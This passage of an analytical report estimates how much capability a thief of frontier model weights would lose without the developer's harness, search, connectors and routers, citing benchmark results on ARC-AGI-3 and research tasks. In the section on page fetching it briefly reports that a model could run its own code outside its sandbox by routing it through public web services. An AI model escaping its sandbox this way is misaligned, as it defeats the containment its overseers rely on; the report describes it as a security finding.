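Truncation also keeps the context nearly full for most of a long game, which can slightly impair the model's performance. It probably raises costs too, because caching works only if the start of the prompt stays the same, and deleting the oldest messages changes it. Still, a harness can do well with truncation if it stores information elsewhere. ARC Prize (2026), the nonprofit behind the puzzle games, awarded first place in a contest round to The Duck, a system that drops its oldest messages but keeps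 the game state in Python variables. The Duck ran an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, on local hardware.

With retained reasoning, the harness leaves the model's thoughts in the history, so on move 41 the model can read what it concluded on move 40. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol then thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent strategies. But the retained text will still fill the context window if the game is long enough.

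Compaction deals with that limit by replacing the history with a summary. A good summary would state in one sentence that the red tile opens the door, so the model could use that rule for the rest of the game without the board from move 40 in its context.

### How Codex compacts a session

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, traced the procedure in Codex's public source code:

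1. Codex compares the length of the conversation with a threshold, which it sets for each model somewhat below the context window.
2. When the conversation crosses the threshold, Codex sends all of it to the model with fixed instructions to write a summary. The threshold has to be below the window because the whole conversation must still fit into this call.
3. Codex replaces the conversation with the summary.
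4. The agent loop continues from the summary, and the history begins to grow again.

Only one of Codex's two code paths for this procedure works the same way for any model, although Tirmazi and colleagues describe the procedure as the same for all models. The local path produces a plain-text summary and works with models from any provider, according to *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). For OpenAI's own models, Codex sends the conversation to a special address on OpenAI's servers and receives a shorter list of items. One item is encrypted and, according to OpenAI's documentation, carries forward key state and reasoning.

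A thief would have the local path but not the software behind the server path. Bolin describes the server version as more efficient but gives no scores for either, so it is unclear how much a thief would lose by using plain-text summaries.

Codex shows users a warning that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. Each compaction starts from the previous summary, so a detail that one summary leaves out is missing from all later ones. Most agents keep the full transcript on disk, but summarising it afresh for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with Claude Fable 5, reading a history of 800,000 tokens costs $8 and writing a summary of 100,000 tokens costs $5. The writing alone takes about 26 minutes.

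### What any summary must lose

Tirmazi and colleagues also put a lower limit on how much room a summary needs. In their model, *X* is the set of items in the history, such as decisions and error messages. A condenser turns *X* into a message of at most *B* bits:

*m* = Cond(*X*), with |*m*| ≤ *B*

An adversary then picks a question *q*, and an interpreter must answer it from the message alone by computing Int(*m*, *q*). In Codex, the condenser is the call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is a later call that reads it. This is hard because the condenser must write the message before anyone knows the question.

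Computer scientists had already studied this problem as one-way communication, in which Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question about it, and Alice may send Bob a single message. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest *B* that achieves a given error rate equals the length of the shortest message Alice could send to achieve the same rate. Known limits on Alice's message therefore also apply to compaction.

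They also compare writing a summary with selecting which items to keep. Rolling truncation is a simple form of selection. For one family of questions about *n* items, even the best possible selection needs more room than a free-form message, by a factor that grows with log *n*.

These limits apply to a developer's servers as much as to a thief's computer, so a developer can have an advantage only by getting closer to them. Anthropic's compaction service fell far short of them in one test. Tirmazi and colleagues gave it a set of 15,000 items and told it that all later questions would ask whether some item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a table of bits designed for such questions, made far fewer errors. By the standard formula, a Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits per item to keep false positives at 1%, or 18 kilobytes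 for the whole set. However, people rarely need a summary to preserve thousands of arbitrary items, and the test provides little evidence of how well the service preserves the plan of a software project.

### The two settings that tripled a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An agent sees a grid in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, and has to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning. The public set has 25 games of six to ten levels each. ARC Prize keeps other games unpublished and uses the Semi-Private set for its official scores. That set had 55 games when ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

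The score rewards efficient play. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

min((*h* / *a*)², 1.15)

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that never finishes gets 0%. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%. Because the ratio of human actions to agent actions is squared, a score of 50% does not mean that the agent solved half the levels.

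In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public set twice. In ARC Prize's official harness, which discarded reasoning and truncated the history, the model scored 13.3%. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A thief who ran the weights in the official harness would get 35% of the score they reach with both settings on. OpenAI did not publish a score for each setting separately, so a thief could not tell from this experiment which one to restore first.

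### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

OpenAI had tested its own model on public games. In September, ARC Prize ran a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the Semi-Private games. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward visible notes that it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's context features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort. The last column shows the Standard score divided by the Provider Adapter score.

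| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 64% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 60% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 55% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 39% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 18% |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 36% |

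A thief who used only the Standard harness, at its best effort level, would recover 63% of the best Provider Adapter score. If the thief already had a model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the Semi-Private set in the Standard harness, the thief would recover 60% of the gain over that model. At low effort, the share drops to 18%.

The Standard harness scored lower and also cost more, between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much as the Provider Adapter at every effort level. On games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. Within the Standard harness, maximum effort was the cheapest setting, probably because a model that reasons too little about each move has to make many more moves.

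Wasted moves don't explain most of the gap, however. Both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level in 167 cases, out of 480 if ARC Prize ran all 25 public and 55 Semi-Private games at all six levels. The Provider Adapter scored at least 96.7% at every level on the Semi-Private games, so the Standard harness probably failed to finish in most of the remaining cases.

In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to none, so there should have been little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter still led by 61.5 points. Something else must have produced that lead, most likely the way the harness preserves older history. Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Perhaps a model that can't think privately writes more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the Standard harness does keep. ARC Prize did not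 test this, and since its policy is to run each test only once, part of the difference could be chance.

People who ignore the harness can also misjudge progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the benchmark now barely separates the leading products.

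### Why ARC Prize and OpenAI chose different harnesses

ARC Prize designed the benchmark to measure a model's general intelligence, not the intelligence of people who had built a system for the task. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Using the same minimal harness for every model also puts models from different developers on equal terms. ARC Prize adds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down.

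OpenAI responds that no harness is neutral. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and to summaries of long conversations, and it deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions that few of its users encounter. Another point of dispute, according to The Decoder, was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of API (the interface through which outside programs call a model) that lacked some features.

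ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, which is reasonable because they measure different things. For judging a theft, OpenAI's settings are the better measure of the product. The Standard harness is a poor measure of what a thief could achieve with the weights, because thieves can use any harness they can find or write, and ARC Prize's reason for excluding human ingenuity doesn't apply to them.

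### Whether the gap would protect the developer

Encryption hides a model's reasoning only from people who use the model through the developer's servers. The weights produce reasoning as ordinary text, so a thief who runs them can read it and keep it in the history. Compacting the history takes one more call to the same model, with instructions to summarise. The thief would still have to format the reasoning and summaries roughly as the model saw them in training, and that format depends on how the developer fitted the model to its product.

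Paying customers can also use the features that the Provider Adapter relies on, which TNW notes are documented and available to any developer. The 37-point gap between Astra's best scores therefore shows how much Astra loses without these features, and a competent thief would have no reason to leave them off.

Outsiders have also matched or beaten such scores with their own harnesses. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports that score for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The team published its code, so a thief of Opus 5's weights could download it and, on these numbers, more than triple the model's score.

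However, the two numbers come from different games. Strands counts 25 games, the size of the public set. The 30.16% is an official score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and official scores use the Semi-Private set. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort because it lacked time. NVIDIA (2026) makes the same mismatched comparison for its AVO harness, with which Opus 5 completed all 183 public levels and scored 100%.

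The mismatch in games affects the comparison in two opposite ways. The higher score came from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the Semi-Private ones. But anyone can study the public games while building a harness, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* treats outside scores on them as self-reported. The Strands harness also let Opus 5 use a command line and write programs, which the official test did not. The 70-point difference therefore combines the effects of better memory, better tools and a different set of games.

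On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.35% for the same model and games in a harness called Schema, where the model writes a program that simulates each game, checks it against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. The researchers reran, at a higher effort level, every game that had scored below 80 and kept the better result. This inflates the figure, but it is unlikely to account for a 57-point lead over OpenAI's settings.

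### A complete log instead of a summary

The Strands harness builds on a method from Duke University that avoids the choice between keeping history and summarising it. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the harness append every board, action and result to a text file. The file can grow to more than 320,000 lines, far too long for any context window, but the model never reads all of it. Instead, it looks up past events with a text search or a short program. For example, it can list every time the score changed, or test a theory about the rules against all the moves so far.

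The method avoids the theoretical limit on summaries described above because the model can go back to the full record once the question is known, instead of relying on a summary written beforehand.

Fox and colleagues measured what the log adds by testing the same coding agent with and without it. Without the log, the agent could still write its own notes and programs. Both versions played the 25 public games with at most 500 actions per game. The log raised the average score by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model. With GPT-5.5, the score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

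Much of the benefit depended on being able to search the log with code. When GPT-5.5 could only read files, it scored 23.1%. A text search tool raised that to 27.2%, and Python to 38.3%. Deleting the model's own notes and programs after every call lowered the score by only half a point with the log, compared with about four points without it. The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show the rules. In one game with two blocks that move together through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. Both versions did well in games where the board does show the rules.

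With a log, the size of the context window had little effect on GPT-5.5's score. When Fox and colleagues made Codex compact its history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the model scored 44.3%, slightly above its usual 41.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without a log, its score fell as the window shrank.

They repeated this test with Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent, a setup close to what a thief would have. Cutting the limit from a million tokens to 100,000 changed the score by at most 0.3 points with the log, but lowered it by more than five points without it. The method also helped in NetHack, a long dungeon game that ends when the player dies. Over five games in a row with the same log, Kimi K3's best progress averaged 11.3%, versus 5.1% without the log. This is some evidence that the method works beyond ARC Prize's puzzles.

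The published Strands code creates a new agent for each batch of moves. Each agent starts with the current board and the log, but no conversation from earlier batches. If the 99.95% figure is accurate, Opus 5 reached it without keeping its private reasoning between batches. A thief who had trouble reproducing a developer's way of retaining reasoning could use a log instead.

A free harness also improves the models that a thief already has, so it doesn't make the stolen weights less important. Fox and colleagues found that, with the log and the same 500-action limit, GPT-5.5 reached 60.1% counting the best of five attempts at each game, while Claude Fable 5 reached 82.1% counting the best of two.

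## Search, retrieval and access to live data

A model's weights don't contain facts that appeared after its training ended, and a log of past moves only lets it look up what it has already seen. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. Someone who ran its weights without tools would have an assistant that knew nothing about events after that June, and the gap would grow every day. Products fill this gap with web search, retrieval from stored documents, code execution and connections to the user's accounts.

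### One research question, from query to citation

Suppose a user asks which European countries relaxed their rules on balcony solar panels this year, and how much power each now allows. The model writes a search query, and the harness passes it to a search engine. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, the engine returns up to ten results. A search result is typically a title, a web address and a short extract, which rarely contain enough information to answer a question.

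The model picks a promising result and calls another tool, which downloads the page and adds its text to the context. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the model must also specify what to look for on the page, such as the limit in watts. Developers have security reasons to restrict this tool. Anthropic found that a model allowed to fetch addresses it made up could run its own code outside the sandbox by routing it through public web services. In later tests, Anthropic let the model open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

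When a model searches the web, one page often leads to another search, and the retrieved text accumulates in the context. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes a harness that deletes all earlier tool calls and results once the context reaches 95,000 tokens. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, instead has the model update short research notes after each web result, and these notes are kept when the context is compacted. Such notes let the model cite a page after its text has been removed from the context.

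If the units differ, the model converts them with a short program, as in the tariff example. It then writes the answer and puts the address of a supporting page after each claim. The product displays each address as a link.

The search engine finds and ranks the results, but the model makes nearly all the other decisions, including what to search for, which page to open and when to stop. Those skills are in the weights, so a thief would get them, though they are far from perfect. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s experiments, when a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

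### Searching a fixed collection of documents

For a company handbook or a legal archive, many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software cuts the documents into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model, a separate neural network, turns each chunk into a vector *d*, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector *q*, and the software scores each chunk by the cosine of the angle between the two:

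sim(*q*, *d*) = *q* · *d* / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Another model often re-ranks the best-scoring chunks. The software then inserts the top few into the prompt. The main model receives none of the chunks before this step.

A thief could rebuild the search system in *Jais 3* from free parts. The paper tests search on a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, indexed with the open-weight embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The main model gets one tool that searches the index and one that reads a full document. At one vector of 4,096 numbers per document and two bytes per number, the index would take up about 0.8 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

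Coding agents don't need embeddings to search code. Barbaste and colleagues examined the source code of eleven harnesses and found none that uses embeddings for this purpose. Most use ripgrep, a fast text-search program, along with file-name patterns, while Aider parses the code and ranks the functions and classes it finds. The researchers give three reasons: code has exact names and explicit structure that a measure of similarity in meaning can't reproduce, it changes so often that stored vectors are soon out of date, and every programmer's machine already has good search tools. OpenClaw, the only harness with embeddings switched on by default, uses them to recall past conversations.

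Engineers' choices about what to leave out are only indirect evidence about performance. But mini-SWE-agent, which searches code with ordinary shell commands, scored about as well as the large products, so text search seems to be enough for this kind of work.

### Reasoning tasks and recent facts

The worst case for a thief is an assistant without any tools, and how much that hurts performance depends on the task. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions, written so that a quick web search won't answer them. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) says retrieval plays a minor role on HLE. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on HLE with and without web search, page fetching and code execution, and R&D World (2026) collected figures for older models from their developers' documents. Anthropic also tested the model on ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems, and Chartography, a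 set of 100 tasks on unusual kinds of chart.

*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers recent facts with 400 English and 400 Chinese questions that AI agents wrote from the live web. Every answer depends on information that became available in 2026. The last column below is the score without tools divided by the score with them.

| Test | Model | No tools | With tools | Share without tools |
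|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 97% |
| HLE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 94% |
| HLE | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 89% |
| HLE | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 86% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 79% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 49% |
| EvoBrowseComp, Chinese | Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.0% | 38.3% | 37% |
| EvoBrowseComp, English | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.0% | 46.2% | 19% |

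Without tools, Opus 4.8 keeps 86% of its score on expert questions but only 19% on recent facts in English.

On HLE, the stronger Claude models in the table gain less from tools, only partly because they have less room to improve. The gain from tools equalled 16% of the questions Opus 4.8 got wrong without them, compared with 10% for Fable 5.1. The choice of weights can matter more than the tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 57.2% on HLE with tools, which is lower than Fable 5.1's score without them, although the two companies' test set-ups may differ.

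Tools made a large difference on Chartography, a reasoning task, but they were only a container with standard software libraries and an image-cropping program. Neither needs the web, and a thief could install both for free. Anthropic didn't report search and code execution separately on HLE, so some of the gains there may also come from running code.

Better weights can't make up for missing search when questions concern recent facts. Wang and colleagues tested four Qwen3.5 models, the largest with about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. Without tools, all four scored below 5% in both languages. With tools, English scores ranged from 25.0% for the smallest to 42.0% for the largest. The largest model scored higher because it was better at finding information, not because it contained more knowledge about 2026.

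Older search benchmarks hide how much models depend on search, because models have since learned many of the answers. BrowseComp, from 2025, has 1,266 hard questions that are supposed to require long web searches, and Astra now scores 91.5% on it. *LiveBrowseComp* found that the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without any tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Small models know much less. In *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-5-mini without search answered at most 2% of questions in a version of BrowseComp, though it answered up to 69% in HotpotQA, an older and easier set. A frontier model's weights therefore also contain many older facts, which a thief could use without a search engine.

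*LiveBrowseComp* is designed to keep models from answering from memory. Its 335 questions depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. All eleven models tested scored below 2% without search and between 28.0% and 43.2% with it.

### Renting a search engine

A thief doesn't need their own search engine to get scores like these. *LiveBrowseComp* used web search rented from serper.dev, which resells Google results, and page reading rented from Jina. *LifeSearch* (2026), which ran twelve models on 203 research tasks in one shared harness, links to the same search vendor. With rented search, GPT-5.4 answered 43.2% of *LiveBrowseComp*'s questions correctly. Human searchers had to try for at least two hours before giving up, and they solved 31%.

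None of these tests compares the same model using its developer's own search and using rented search, so the size of any advantage from the developer's own search is unknown. Developers' published scores don't settle the question either. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly from the output in OpenAI's benchmark runs, partly because the available tools differ.

A bad index could make a model less accurate than having no search at all, though. In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the right answer from a fixed collection and left in the irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models that averaged 26.1% without search fell to 6.2% when they searched this collection, again counting the best of four attempts. The models kept looking for support for their guesses, didn't find it, and often abandoned answers that had been right. This is an extreme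 case, because no real search engine is missing exactly the useful pages, but it suggests that a thief should test a cheap search service before relying on it.

Limits on searching can also affect a model's score. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 34.5% of the English questions at high reasoning effort but only 16.5% at maximum effort, where it exceeded the limit on three-quarters of them. A thief who pays for every search would have to weigh the cost of more searches against the model's score.

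A thief could hardly rebuild the index itself. A Google executive testified in the US antitrust case that the company's index held about 400 billion documents in 2020, roughly four million times as many as the fixed collection in *Jais 3*. Storing that many documents is expensive, and the operator has to keep revisiting pages as they change. Few companies besides Google and Microsoft run a large general web index, so most others depend on them directly or through resellers. That access can end, as it did in August 2025 when Microsoft shut down its Bing search interface for outside developers and pointed customers to a more restricted service within its own cloud. A search vendor also sees every query, which would be a risk for someone trying to keep a theft secret.

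### Publishers and blocked crawlers

The harness may find a page but be unable to read it. Websites use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should not open. Anthropic says that the crawler it uses to collect training data follows these instructions and does not open pages behind a login. A thief could ignore robots.txt, but some sites also block automated traffic. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites newly joining its service.

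Developers get around some of these barriers by paying for licences. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, for example, lets it show material from *The Wall Street Journal* and other newspapers in answers to users. Such a licence is a contract with a named company, so a thief could not use it and could not easily sign one of their own. They could still read the articles through ordinary subscriptions, at least on a small scale.

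It is unclear how much licensed material improves answers. *EvoBrowseComp* and *LiveBrowseComp* both use facts that anyone can check on the public web, so their scores would not reflect the benefit. The benefit is probably largest for news and specialist publications, and close to zero for programming.

### Open copies of "deep research"

Deep research products run dozens of searches for one question and write a long report with citations. Within days of OpenAI launching Deep Research in February 2025, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built an open version in 24 hours. It scored about 55% on GAIA, a test of multi-step assistant tasks, compared with about 67% for OpenAI's product. Part of the gap came from the model, since the copy used OpenAI's o1 and the product used a version of the newer o3.

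By 2026, free harnesses, which a thief could also use, could beat that generation of products. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tested LangChain's free Open Deep Research with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and search rented from the company Tavily. On 24 cases, this combination covered 57.1% of what the graders looked for, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research. The same DeepSeek model covered only 45.4% in the benchmark's own, plainer research framework. That 11.7-point difference between harnesses is much larger than most of the differences in the repeated coding tests, although 24 cases is a small sample.

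*Dr.Credit* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a thief, because it gives a strong general model, Kimi K3, a set of tools that the researchers made themselves. Three of its benchmarks also have scores for commercial products:

| System | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | ResearchRubrics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 with the researchers' tools | 76.7 | 48.4 | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.2 | 46.9 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
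| Gemini Deep Research | 68.5 | 48.8 | 61.5 | 59.6 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 75.3 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 55.4 |

Kimi K3's average score is within a point of the best product's. But the products' scores come from earlier papers, which may have tested older versions, so the current products could be well ahead.

Human readers preferred the current products. For *QUEST* (2026), four annotators ranked reports on 100 tasks from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), without knowing which system had written them. OpenAI's product, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had an average rank of 1.83. Gemini's had 2.09, and QUEST, which its developers trained entirely on synthetic tasks, had 2.29. Tongyi DeepResearch, which *Argus* (2026) lists among the earlier open systems, came last with 3.79. Each system ran a different model, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of OpenAI's lead came from its model and how much from its harness,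 which a thief would lack.

### Mail, files and company systems

Much of what people want from an assistant depends on information that no search engine has, such as last week's emails or a company's sales records. Products reach it through connectors, small programs that translate a model's tool call into a request to another service. Eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. Pi omits MCP by design and has the model use ordinary command-line programs instead.

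A thief could copy this software but not the access that users have granted it. Connectors commonly rely on OAuth, a login procedure in which the user signs in with, say, their mail provider and approves the access that the assistant asks for. The provider then issues a token, a string of characters that the harness sends with each request. The token gives access only to that user's account, and the user can cancel it. OpenHands, Hermes and OpenCode, all open source, already include this procedure. The tokens for a developer's customers are stored outside the weights, along with the other user data that makes an established product valuable.

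How much the lack of access matters depends on whose data the thief wants to use. A company that ran stolen weights on its own mail and files could approve the access itself and would lose almost nothing. A thief who wanted to sell an assistant to the public would need each user's consent. Mail providers such as Google also review outside apps before letting them ask large numbers of people for access to their mail.

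Owning a frontier model isn't what gets a company that access, either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 13 of them for automating work inside companies. Nearly all of the 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, including agents from companies that had developed none of those models.

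## Routers, helper models and repeated sampling

A thief can rent a search engine from a company unrelated to the developer, but the other models in a product are harder to replace because some are as secret as the stolen one. A product may use a router to pick one of several models for a request, or a lead model to give parts of the work to helper models. It may also run one model many times on the same problem and use a checker to select an answer.

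### What a router adds

A router mainly saves money. Suppose a large model costs 10 units per request and a small one costs 1, and the small one handles 80% of requests equally well. A perfect router reduces the average cost to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 units per request. A thief who has only the large model pays 10, about 3.6 times as much, but gets equally good answers.

A router can beat the best single model on quality only if the models fail on different requests, and the gain is usually small. In their essay on compound systems, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues describe FrugalGPT, an early routing method that beat the best single model service by up to 4% at the same cost, or matched it while cutting costs by up to 90%.

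OpenAI trained GPT-5's router partly on users' preference rates and measured correctness, data that a thief would lack. But much cruder routers are in use. According to Google's *gemini gemma*, the company's command-line coding tool can route requests with Gemma 3 1B, an open-weight model with a billion parameters that runs on the user's own computer. Gemma labels each request simple or complex in about 100 milliseconds, and the tool then sends simple requests to Gemini Flash and complex ones to Gemini Pro.

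A thief could also use a ready-made router. LiteLLM's *Recommended Configurations* lists sets of models for handling requests of increasing difficulty. For sets from a single company, it recommends classifying requests with heuristic rules. Another set uses a DeepSeek model for the easiest requests, Kimi K3 for harder ones and Claude Opus 5 for the hardest reasoning. Someone who had stolen Opus 5 could use it for the hardest reasoning and run open-weight models for the rest.

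### From GPT-5's router to a thinking slider

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many users thought it was a single model, as Fortune (2025) reported, and many blamed the router for poor answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after the launch that the router had been out of action for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. The weights had not changed, so a thief who ran the reasoning model directly would not have had the problem.

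OpenAI soon added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking settings. According to The Decoder, some users suspected the router of using cheap models for questions that were expensive to answer. The router also sent people to the expensive model, and Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%.

Four months later, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* dates the change to 11 December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number of affected users in the hundreds of millions. Automatic selection remained elsewhere for a while, and TechRadar found it switched on by default in a later menu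 with Instant, Thinking and Pro options.

In August 2026, OpenAI largely removed the choice between a fast model and a reasoning model for Plus and Pro subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), one model now gave both instant and slower answers, and users set the amount of thinking with a slider. By December, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed GPT-6 Sol at four levels, from Instant to Extra High. Only the Pro level used a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

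This makes a single stolen file more useful. In 2025, a thief of GPT-5's reasoning model would have lacked the model that answered most questions, while a thief of GPT-6 Sol would have the model used for four of the five levels. But one name can cover two versions. OpenAI tuned the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat and kept a different version in Codex and in Work, its product for longer tasks, so a thief who copied "GPT-5.6 Sol" would get only one of them.

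### Which products change models during a conversation

In most current chat products the user picks the model, but several products can still change it partway through a conversation.

| Product | Who picks the model at first | What can bring in another model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Plus and Pro plans | The user | A usage limit or a safety check |
| ChatGPT Voice | The user, for search and reasoning | A search or a harder question |
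| Claude apps with Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 | The user | A safety check |
| Gemini app, paid plans | The user | A usage limit |
| ChatGPT and Gemini apps, free plans | The company | Nothing: the plan has one chat model |
| Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI, on Auto | A router | The difficulty of the task |

According to an OpenAI help page, users on the $200 plan who reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro are automatically switched to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. According to an October version of the page, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" on Plus and Pro plans no longer changes the thinking level, but OpenAI can still switch models for safety. In ChatGPT Voice, a speech model called GPT-Live-1 talks with the user, and since September 2026 it has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions, according to OpenAI.

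Anthropic's apps switch models only when a safety classifier flags something. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the app reruns the blocked request on a less capable model, labels the answer with that model's name and keeps using that model until the user switches back. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the same procedure for Fable. Third-party programs that use Claude through the API switch this way only if their developers set it up.

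Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, reports that the Gemini app's menu shows free users only an "Auto" option. But Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* says the free plan includes only one model, Flash-Lite, so "Auto" has no larger model to choose. Paying users can pick larger models, and Google's *Use Gemini Apps* says they can still use Flash-Lite after reaching their limit.

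Routing by difficulty is still common in search and in coding tools, where a long task mixes easy and hard steps. Google's *Gemini CLI model selection (/model command)* recommends the Auto setting for most users. In November 2025, Google announced that its search engine would send subscribers' hardest questions to Gemini 3 and use faster models for simpler ones. When a router switches models, the new model cannot reuse the computation that the server has cached for the old one. GitHub's router therefore switches at natural breaks in the cache, according to *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026). GitHub reports fewer wasted tokens and no loss of quality, but does not report any improvement in quality.

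Most of these switches would be useless to a thief, who has no usage limits to enforce and no wish to block requests. The exception is voice, because a thief of Astra would lack the speech model and would need either an open-weight one or separate programs that turn speech into text and back.

### A lead model and its helpers

In an agent team, a lead model splits a job into parts and writes instructions for each helper model. Each helper runs its own agent loop with its own context window and sends back a short result. The lead model combines the results and may start more helpers. The helpers can work at the same time, and the team can read far more text than fits into one context window.

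Anthropic described such a system in June 2025. Claude Opus 4 led a team of Claude Sonnet 4 helpers on research tasks such as finding every board member of the technology companies in the S&P 500. On Anthropic's internal test, the team scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. Anthropic found that token use by itself explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, so much of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens. Early versions sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question.

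*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, giving them all the same budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt on average. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

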